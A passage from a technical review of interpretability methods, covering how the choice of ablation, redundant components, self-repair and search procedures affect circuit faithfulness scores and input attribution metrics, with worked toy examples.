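The paper's most independent evidence comes from a different application, reading a prediction from the middle of the network. Li and Janson replace the output of every later attention layer at the last word with a fitted constant, so that no more information can arrive from earlier words, and let the rest of the model finish the computation. They compare this method with the tuned lens, a trained linear map from a middle layer's activations to those of the final layer. Their method has a lower prediction loss, but this is only weak evidence because they trained the constants to match the model's final prediction.

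They then altered the middle-layer activations and checked whether the prediction read from them changed in the same way as the model's real output. The version with constants matched the model's change more closely at every layer, in both size and direction. In text classification, predictions from a middle layer can be more accurate than the model's final answer, especially when the prompt contains wrong examples. This gain in accuracy was larger with the constants than with the tuned lens on 12 of 15 datasets when the examples were correct, and on 11 of 15 when they were wrong. Li and Janson had not fitted the constants to any of these results. The results show that fitted constants are useful for reading predictions, but they are not a test of whether the optimal gap correctly measures how important a component is.

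### When the choice of replacement changes the conclusion

For single components, a gentler replacement sometimes changes only the size of the effects. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first feed-forward block of GPT-2-small ranked highest for recalling facts under both zero and mean ablation, although the paper's main contrast was weaker with the mean. The ranking in *Conditional Co-Ablation* was stable under zero, mean and resampled values, and under random values with the same average and spread. In such cases, a researcher who only wants to know which component matters most has little reason to worry about the difference in effect size.

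Circuits are more fragile, because testing one means replacing most of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits using replacement values from altered prompts. When it used mean ablation instead, circuits for completing code documentation scored zero in two models, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits worked better on the range of inputs they came from than on other ranges. This difference was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, it reversed in two models. These tests evaluate a circuit together with the values that surround it, and under optimal ablation those values include thousands of fitted numbers.

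*Through the Looking Glass* gives a counterexample to the idea that the gentlest replacement is the most informative. When only the parts that a prediction needed were kept, replacing the rest with zeros preserved the most predictions, but for a reason unrelated to the circuit. The zeros also removed the components that had been lowering the predicted word's score, so that score could end up higher than in the intact model. Li and Janson's loss offers some protection against this because it penalises any departure from the intact model's probabilities, in either direction. A fitted constant could still reduce the loss by making one error cancel another.

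Keeping only a set of components can also give a different impression of its importance than removing it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit in a small Llama model with a set of attention heads labeled "near-zero". With all other heads set to zero, the circuit retained 56.7% of the model's accuracy and the near-zero heads retained 43.9%. Removing the circuit cut accuracy by 34.6%, but removing the near-zero heads cut it by only 3.8%. Heads that the model hardly needs can thus score fairly well when they are the only ones left, either because other heads duplicate their work or because the zeroed heads were interfering.

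A researcher who worries about spoofing does not have to look for the least damaging replacement. Another option is to estimate the damage that replacement does by itself and subtract it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) does this for models that watch an ultrasound video and estimate the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. It fills the heart chamber with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the scan, does the same to a region of equal area outside the chamber, and computes

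u = |change after replacing the chamber| − |change after replacing the other region|

This applies the idea behind the shuffled control for image classifiers to the input. It involves no fitting, and u can be zero or negative, so the procedure does not guarantee a favorable result. But it depends on the control region being a fair match. If the model relies on something in that region, the subtraction removes too much and the chamber will look less important than it is.

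## Effects hidden by redundancy, and ablations built to expose them

Subtracting a control corrects an ablation effect that is too large, but an effect can also be too small, because other components carry the same information as the ablated one or take over when it is removed.

### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose two components, A and B, both have the value 1 on "yes" inputs and 0 on "no" inputs, and the two kinds of input are equally common. The model computes a logical OR, giving "yes" a probability of 0.99 if at least one component is 1 and 0.01 if both are 0. As in the earlier example, flipping a confident answer to its opposite counts as a change of 4.50 nats.

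| Intervention | Loss on "yes" inputs | Loss on "no" inputs | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 4.50 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Resample A | 0 | 2.25 | 1.13 |

A researcher who zeroes the components one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they decide every answer. Optimal ablation gives the same result, because zero is already a constant that does no damage. If the researcher fixes both components, the gap is at least 0.64 nats whichever constants are used, because the model then gives the same probability on every input. Resampling A alone reveals an effect, but only because it sometimes inserts a 1 on a "no" input, which Li and Janson would call spoofing.

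With a third copy, even that sign disappears. If A, B and C all carry the answer and the model follows the majority, replacing any one of them with any value from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because the other two still agree.

### Later components that compensate

A and B are both active all the time, but in trained models a second component may become more active only after the first one fails. *The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. It measures each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls under resample ablation of the layer, when later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts,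 the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later layers.

A later attention layer compensated by increasing its contribution, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The direct effect and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where they shared 92% of their variance. The model compensated even though it had trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to do so.

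If another layer takes over the work of an ablated layer, the ablated layer was contributing, and the ablation understates its role. The case is less clear when a later component had been cancelling part of the ablated component's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a component that adds some amount to a word's score and a later one that responds by removing 70% of that amount. Ablating the first component removes both changes, so the score falls by only 30% of the amount it added. That is also the component's net effect in the intact model, so the ablation does not understate its role.

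Cancellation of this kind is also common when nobody intervenes on the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the activations. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Each layer also adjusted its reversal to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. GPT-2, the model used in much of the ablation research, was one of the two families without this pattern.

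Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on general text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than backup. Before producing an output, a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. For one head, on the words where it mattered most, the amplification occurred in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation. Some self-repair is therefore a by-product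 of the intervention. Rushing and Nanda think the problem for circuits is limited, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a greatly reduced effect stands out. Borderline components could still be misclassified.

### Searching for the backups

A researcher who suspects backups can remove the main components first and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores each component by its ablation effect with the main components removed, minus its effect with them in place. In the OR example, B's effect rises from 0 to 2.25 once A is removed. The paper proves that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score computed from those quantities can tell them apart.

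In GPT-2-small, three heads do most of the copying of the right name in the Mary and John task. Ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together lowers the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the reductions from ablating each group alone.

The new score ranked the backups above other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score taken from the intact model and 0.5 for chance. A general disturbance does not explain the result, because removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an accuracy of only 0.40. Rescaling does not explain it either, because holding the scale fixed raised the accuracy to 0.983.

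Another of the paper's measures compares how a circuit and the full model respond to losing the three main heads. It was less reliable, because a circuit can match the size of the model's response without containing the right heads. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to the circuit cut the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads picked by a cruder method cut it to 0.18, although removing those heads reproduced the effect of removing the real backups much less closely.

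The method also needs someone to supply the main set. In eight other models, the heads it selected were better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next most obvious candidates in only five.

### Conditional collapse

Ablation can miss an important component even when nothing compensates for its removal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows this with a simplified model that answers "yes" if a sum is positive and "no" if it is negative.

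Take a constant of 0.5 and three components. On input X each component contributes 1, so the total is 3.5 and the answer is "yes". On input Y each contributes −0.5, so the total is −1 and the answer is "no". The researcher now intervenes on Y:

- Copying one component's value from X moves the total by 1.5, to 0.5, and the answer changes to "yes".
- Removing one component moves the total by 0.5, to −0.5, and the answer is still "no".
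- Removing all three leaves 0.5, so the model now says "yes" to both inputs.

Copying measures the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, while removal measures its contribution on one of them. Khemais proves that neither quantity limits the other. The last outcome is conditional collapse, in which the model stops distinguishing the inputs. The exact theorem states that both totals collapse to the midpoint of their original values if and only if the removed components account for the whole difference between the totals and the amounts removed on the two inputs sum to zero. Here those amounts are 3 and −1.5, so both totals end at 0.5 instead of the midpoint, 1.25.

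Khemais concludes that a component may matter even if ablating it gives a negative result, and that a successful copy does not show the component to be necessary. "Negative" here means that the answer stayed the same. A graded measure such as Δ would have detected the change from −1 to −0.5. The OR example is harder for ablation because the gap is zero.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to recall a symbol's partner. A marker shows whether the symbol appears plainly or in a fixed code. In one network, copying a single feed-forward block's output between the two formats changed the answer in 85% of cases. Removing the corresponding directions from the block's weights left 57% of answers correct. Because that ablation did a lot of damage, the result is more a disagreement between the two methods than a negative result.

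Five other networks provided 39 sets of components to remove. The simplified model assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. The further a network departed from this assumption, the worse the theory predicted its answers (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 sets had suggested that the theory could be trusted when the departure was below a clear threshold, but nine of the 39 sets contradicted this, and Khemais withdrew the claim.

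The evidence from an ordinary language model is weaker. In a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais looked for the same patterns in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five versions of the Mary and John task. Collapse and the disagreement between copying and removal appeared in most versions, but each was weak or absent in at least one. The theory proves that ablation can mislead in this way, but how often it does so in large models is still unknown.

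### Effects that exist only under intervention

Removing several components at once takes a model further from normal operation, so an experiment may find effects that the model never produces by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention and found that each produced activations that differed from normal ones by more than normal samples differ from each other.

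Combining values from normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the horizontal coordinate from one normal point and the vertical coordinate from another can give a point 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc.

Sometimes the difference is harmless. It may lie in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, or it may change the size of a value when later layers use only the sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a difference is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final output can still disturb the intermediate steps, which matters if the claim is about those steps.

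Their harmful case is a small circuit with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The circuit assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two normal activations. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the B activations, hoping to turn them into A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
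|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B inputs now count as A, so the experiment seems to succeed. But the first counts as A only through unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. If the researcher moves the altered activation to the nearest blend of normal A activations, the effect vanishes. But this check also has a weakness, because the nearest blend is the average of the two A activations. Its sum is 0, so the circuit would not classify even this average as A. Mean ablation can have the same problem.

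An intervention can also leave the output unchanged in every situation tested and still change it in others. In an extended version of the circuit, a signal from the context normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third class, C. After the intervention, 0.75 is enough. A test that used only signals weaker than that would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training interventions to stay close to normal activations. In an artificial task, this cut the distance from normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They note that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

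A fully dormant backup fits their definition of a hidden pathway, since it acts only when someone intervenes. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2-small also copy names in ordinary text, which makes these heads a milder case. Removing the main heads shows how the model behaves without them, not how the intact model finds the name.

### Random and worst-case masks

Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces, builds a search for hidden effects into its training. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, which a small trained network predicts. During training, the method multiplies the piece by a mask

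m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. A piece with g = 0 can be anywhere from fully removed to fully present, independently of the others. Training penalises any change in the model's output, and it also penalises importance, because otherwise the method could simply give every piece an importance of 1.

Suppose A and B from the OR example are separate pieces. On a "yes" input, at least one must have nonzero importance, because otherwise some masks would remove both and change the answer. Marking one as important is enough to prevent this, and the penalty favours marking only one. The test therefore ensures that the function appears in the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model has a spare.

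The stricter rule also identifies pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece raises a score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could discard them. But removing either one alone changes the score, so both count as important under the rule.

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combinations. The chance that ten particular pieces with zero importance all lose at least 90% of their strength in the same draw is one in ten billion. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added masks chosen by gradient search to do as much damage as possible, the reverse of optimal ablation. The search can weaken each piece only as far as its importance value g allows, so it cannot weaken a piece with g = 1.

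On a language model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 had any importance at a given position in the text. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. Random masks raised it to 2.84, and removing the unimportant pieces outright raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff.

Results were much worse with the worst-case masks, with the KL divergence from the original model rising from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Training had minimised damage from masks of this kind, so a low figure would have been partly circular, but that objection doesn't apply to the high figures. They show that many pieces marked as unimportant can still wreck the output when masked in the right combination.

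### Whether the worst case overstates importance

The worst case overestimates what a piece normally does, because thousands of pieces are free to vary at any position, and a search can line up their small leftover effects in a pattern that no text would produce. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but they want some so that explanations of single inputs can combine into a general account of the model. Such an account has to include every piece that any input needs, so each piece should be harmless on the inputs that do not need it.

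The result also depends on which values the search may use. Masks in parameter decomposition can only range from removing a component to leaving it fully present. A search over activations with no such limit could insert enormous values and make almost any connected component look decisive. A search may also miss the least or the most damaging value, so the true range can be wider than the reported one. Readers therefore need to know which values the search allowed and how long it ran.

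With those details, the two extremes are more informative together than either is alone. The ranges below are for single components in the toy examples, with constants between 0 and 1.

| Component | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decides every answer alone ("yes" on 90% of inputs) | 0.29 | 4.05 |
| One of two copies (OR) | 0 | 2.25 |
| One of three copies (majority) | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

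No constant can replace the component if even the smallest gap is large. If even the largest gap is small, setting this component alone to any allowed value does little harm. When the range is wide, as for one of two copies, the model can work without the component, but the component's value can still change the answer. The researcher then has to find out whether the damaging values occur in normal operation. Because the range for a single component can't distinguish one of three copies from an irrelevant part, the researcher also has to test combinations.

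## Circuit scores used both to find a circuit and to judge it

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is claimed to carry out a model's behaviour. To test the claim, researchers keep the circuit, replace the value of everything else, and compare the output with the intact model's. They count a close match as evidence for the claim. But most methods for finding circuits choose connections by much the same comparison, so a good score may only mean that the search found connections that score well on it.

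### Scoring a circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. On the Mary and John task, researchers usually record the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, turn it into a faithfulness score:

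f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference, and m(nothing) is its value when every component is ablated. A circuit that recovers none of the behaviour scores 0, and one that matches the intact model's logit difference scores 1, or 100%. Other studies use the KL divergence from the intact model's probabilities, which is lower for a more faithful circuit.

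### Searching for the score

Even a small model can have tens of thousands of connections, so researchers automate the search. ACDC removes each connection in turn and leaves it out if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) saves time by estimating the effect of every connection from gradients. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the original prompt and an altered version of it. Edge-SP trains a mask that removes as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's.

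*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models check arithmetic, is the clearest example of a search that runs until the score is good. It ranked connections by estimated effect, kept the top 100, and added 20 at a time until faithfulness was between 99% and 101%. The final score therefore shows only that the search met its stopping rule. The informative result is the number of connections needed to reach that range.

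The overlap is less obvious with ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used it to extract 75 circuits from five language models and reported their KL divergence as faithfulness, although ACDC had already used KL divergence to decide whether to keep each connection. The study evaluated the circuits on fresh prompts, which rules out memorisation, and each one beat 100 random circuits of the same size. That comparison is a weaker check than it looks, because any search that works at all should beat random circuits. Removing the circuits gave more independent evidence, because ACDC does not optimise for the effect of removal. For 69 of the 75 circuits, the model got every answer wrong once the circuit was removed.

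*MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to find circuits, acknowledges that a faithful circuit may be an artefact of the agent's reward. It checks whether the circuit contains the components that people had identified, whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. The first check is the most independent, but the people who identified those components also relied on ablation.

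### Components that work against the answer

Some components lower the right answer's score, and leaving them out of a circuit can make the circuit look better than it is. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of four components' contributions. A adds 4, B adds 2, C subtracts 2 and D subtracts 1, so the intact model's logit difference is 3.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
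| A and B | 6 | 200% |
| A | 4 | 133% |
| A and D | 3 | 100% |
| A and C | 2 | 67% |
| A, B, C and D | 3 | 100% |

If a higher score is always better, the best-scoring circuit leaves out every component that works against the answer. If the target is instead 100%, the circuit of A and D gets a perfect score even though it omits two components with sizeable effects that cancel out.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, notes that choosing connections by their signed effects would give a better-performing circuit but leave out connections that hurt performance. It therefore ranks connections by the absolute size of their effects. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also selected by absolute size, but one of its circuits, for a type of sentence that misleads readers about its grammar, still had a faithfulness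 of 348%. Lowering the threshold for inclusion moved the scores towards 100%, though not steadily.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts of a model that help with a task and explaining everything the model does on it. For both aims, they plot faithfulness against circuit size, using ten sizes from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Their measure for the first aim, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under this curve, so higher is better and scores above 100% add to it. Their measure for the second, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and the 100% line, so 0 is best and scores above 100% count against the method.

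CMD would penalise the circuit of A and B. It would not penalise the circuit of A and D at that size, but scoring circuits at many sizes gives some protection, because adding B before C would raise faithfulness to 167%.

Separating the two aims doesn't remove the advantage of optimising for the test. UGS, a mask-training method that learns to preserve the model's behaviour, was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, which Mueller and colleagues find unsurprising given what it optimises. They also tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation, and the methods that had used it in their search did best. For EAP on the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the CMD was 0.03 when the search used counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Random circuits scored 0.75.

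The same benchmark includes a small model with a built-in circuit for this task, which it uses to measure how well each method ranks the circuit's connections above the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The three versions of EAP scored 0.73, 0.78 and 0.77 on this test, so counterfactual ablation no longer led. The result comes from only one small model, but it suggests that much of the earlier lead came from finding and testing circuits in the same way.

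### Details that move the score

The original study of the Mary and John circuit reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed how much this figure depends on the ablation method. The circuit consists of particular connections at particular words, but the 87% came from ablating whole attention heads, which leaves some connections outside the circuit intact. Ablating connections instead gave a median score well over 100%. Ablating with resampled values lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every word instead of only the relevant ones. Seven earlier circuit studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

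The score also depends on whether results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, for an average of 538%. The original study divided averages, which is equivalent to dividing totals. On single prompts, its circuit's score ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

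*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) defends dividing totals taken over all prompts. It argues that a prompt on which the model's own logit difference is tiny can produce an alarming percentage even when the circuit has no major fault. It also argues that discovery methods add up their scores over prompts, so a measure that does the same is better suited to judging them. This is a good reason to use the measure to check whether a search achieved its aim, but it is a drawback when seeking evidence about the mechanism, because it makes the test more like what the search optimised.

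### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness at least picks the better of two circuits. They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness, F, is the negative of the average KL divergence from the intact model on 100 prompts. Behaviour, Q, is how often the circuit's top answer matches the intact model's on 100 other prompts, including when the model is wrong. (On Greater-Than, Q is instead how often the circuit completes the year correctly.) For two circuits of equal size, call the one with the higher Q better (B) and the other worse (W). The pair is misranked if

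Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Besides comparing the edited circuits described earlier, Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four language-model tasks: Mary and John, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation, and spelling out acronyms. They then compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked for each type of ablation used to compute it. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from following the score on those pairs.

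| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Random guessing would misrank half the pairs, so several of these rates are poor. Other formulas did about as badly as KL divergence. Under resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs, a score based on probability differences misranked 17.6%, and one based on logit differences misranked 16.4%.

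But the losses under resampling are small. Each test prompt was run with values from three other prompts, which gives 300 answers on a task with one answer per prompt, so a loss of one percentage point is three answers. Differences of that size could easily be noise. KL divergence and agreement can also rank circuits differently just because they measure different things. Moving an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly changes the KL divergence but can change the top answer, while moving it from 0.99 to 0.60 changes the divergence a lot and leaves the top answer the same.

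Neither explanation accounts well for the larger losses among the edited circuits. On Greater-Than, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampled values to 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the preferred circuit's Q was on average 25.5 points lower than the other circuit's. Across the four tasks, 10,607 of the 16,234 misrankings under zero ablation involved a loss of at least five points, compared with 333 of 2,879 under resampling.

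But Geng and colleagues always measured Q under resample ablation. The rise on Greater-Than therefore shows that ablating with zeros and ablating with resampled values lead to different circuits, and Q was bound to be higher for those found with resampling. One result does support Q, which fell as they replaced more of a published circuit. On the Mary and John task, it dropped from 99% for the original to 48% with three quarters of the connections swapped.

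A single agreement rate can also hide how a circuit differs from the model. If a model answers 95% of prompts correctly, a circuit that always gives the correct answer agrees with it 95% of the time but reproduces none of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The test replaces the input that a circuit's components receive from the rest of the model. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacement input, not because it does what the model normally does.

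To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiment. The circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least half a point, and faithfulness ranked the worse one higher on both sets of prompts. Half of the misrankings came from resample ablation and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. For each pair, the researchers restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model, leaving both circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 selections of signals, ranging from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success if faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher on both the prompts used for the search and the held-out prompts.

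They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. Which circuit looks better can therefore depend on the surroundings, even when every replacement value comes from a real prompt.

The 96% does not estimate how many misrankings context distortion causes, because the researchers selected the cases and gave each up to 50 chances to succeed. The same kind of search might also turn some correct rankings into wrong ones, and knowing how often would help interpret the figure. Geng and colleagues also point out that restored signals may supply information the circuit would not have computed by itself. Restoration is therefore a way to diagnose the problem, not a better score.

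### High scores for different circuits

A faithfulness score also depends on how strictly the test enforces the circuit's boundary. Suppose a circuit includes one of an attention head's hundred outgoing connections. An edge-level test keeps only that connection, while a source-level test keeps all hundred. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two tests on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. The study extracted circuits using words of different frequencies and tested the connections they all shared. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these connections looked nearly sufficient in the source-level test and nearly useless in the edge-level test, with accuracies 85 percentage points apart. In the smallest model, source-level accuracy was 22 points higher.

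The study also ran ACDC three times on words of the same frequency. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did almost as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own. Many different circuits can have nearly the same score, so a high score does not show that one of them is the mechanism. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, measures faithfulness as well as stability across random samples of the data. The stability measure would reveal this kind of variation.

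Stable circuits may still have little to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks in five models. For each prompt, it selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, and it defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the study used individual neurons instead of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, with a gap of 29.4 points, but the median overlap fell to 3.9%.

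On most tasks, ablating the larger components did more damage than ablating an equal number of random components of the same type, so these circuits would pass a common test of importance. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Such blocks may do general work that every task needs, which can be detected by using another task's circuit as the control instead of random components. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, found a similar problem when keeping circuits instead of removing them. A circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful at predicting gender from pronouns than that task's own circuit.

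A circuit's components can depend more on the attribution method than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits that EAP-IG and another method found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Models with a built-in circuit

Researchers who know the circuit in advance can compare a method's output with it directly, without a faithfulness score. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers for this purpose. They assigned each step of a simple program to a part of the network. During training, they copied the value of one step from another input into both the program and the network, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They penalised contributions from outside the circuit in the same way, by copying values into parts that had no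 assigned step.

Researchers can use these models to check whether a method finds a circuit known to be there. On 16 of them, ACDC did clearly better than a version of mask training that selects whole components, although earlier tests on a few tasks had found the two about equal. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

However, the built-in circuit is known only relative to one kind of intervention. Training used values copied from other inputs, so a part outside the circuit could still contribute something constant. Gupta and colleagues found that only the circuit's own parts mattered under mean ablation, but parts outside it also had effects under zero ablation. They suggest that the built-in circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable.

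*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a case in which the choice of ablation changed the verdict on three discovery methods. One connection in a model compiled with Tracr carries only the positions of the tokens. Because these are the same for every input, resample ablation leaves the information intact, while zero ablation destroys it. An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the true circuit, which therefore included this connection, but had searched for the circuit with resampled values, so the methods appeared to fail. When the 2024 study defined the true circuit by resampling and made all three methods work on connections, each recovered it perfectly.

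The same issue affects Geng and colleagues' results on InterpBench. In one model, zero ablation gave an edited circuit a better score than the built-in one in 71.7% of comparisons, although these higher-scoring edited circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. Zero ablation is clearly a bad way to judge circuits in that model, but the model's training had prepared it only for copied values, so the rate may not hold for ordinary models.

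InterpBench models are also very small, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues describe them as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on large language models. But they also found that the gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because of the training, which could explain why EAP and mask training did poorly. This weakens their argument, because a method that relies on gradients might fail on InterpBench and still work on a model trained normally.

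## Scores for input attributions that an explanation can be built to win

An attribution is a narrower claim than a circuit, because it ranks parts of the input without showing how the network used them. Researchers test it in a similar way, by deleting parts of the input, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs.

### Four scores on a three-word review

Let x be a film review of L words, and f(x) the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts for the whole review. Sorting an attribution's values ranks the words. Four common scores are:

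comprehensiveness = average over k = 0 to L of [f(x) − f(x without its top k words)]

sufficiency = average over k = 0 to L of [f(x) − f(only the top k words)]

deletion rank correlation = rank correlation between the words' values and the drops f(x) − f(x without that word)

infidelity = average over deletions D of (sum of the values of the words in D − [f(x) − f(x without D)])²

Higher is better for comprehensiveness and deletion rank correlation, and lower is better for the other two. Infidelity checks whether the values add up to the change a deletion causes, and whoever runs the test chooses the deletions D. The other three scores use only the ranking the values give the words.

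Suppose the review is "Great, superb film". The classifier gives "positive" a probability that depends on which words it receives:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| great, superb, film | 0.90 |
| great, film | 0.86 |
| superb, film | 0.84 |
| great, superb | 0.80 |
| great | 0.80 |
| superb | 0.80 |
| film | 0.50 |
| none | 0.50 |

One attribution gives each word the drop caused by deleting that word alone: film 0.10, great 0.06, superb 0.04. Another ranks the adjectives first: great 0.20, superb 0.15, film 0.05. In the second attribution's order, deleting "great" causes a drop of 0.06, deleting "superb" as well increases the drop to 0.40, and deleting everything leaves it at 0.40. Including the zero for k = 0, the average drop is 0.86/4, or 0.215.

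| Score | Better when | Film first | Adjectives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | high | 0.150 | 0.215 |
| Sufficiency | low | 0.210 | 0.150 |
| Deletion rank correlation | high | 1 | −0.5 |
| Infidelity, deleting one word at a time | low | 0 | 0.0114 |
| Infidelity, deleting both adjectives | low | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |

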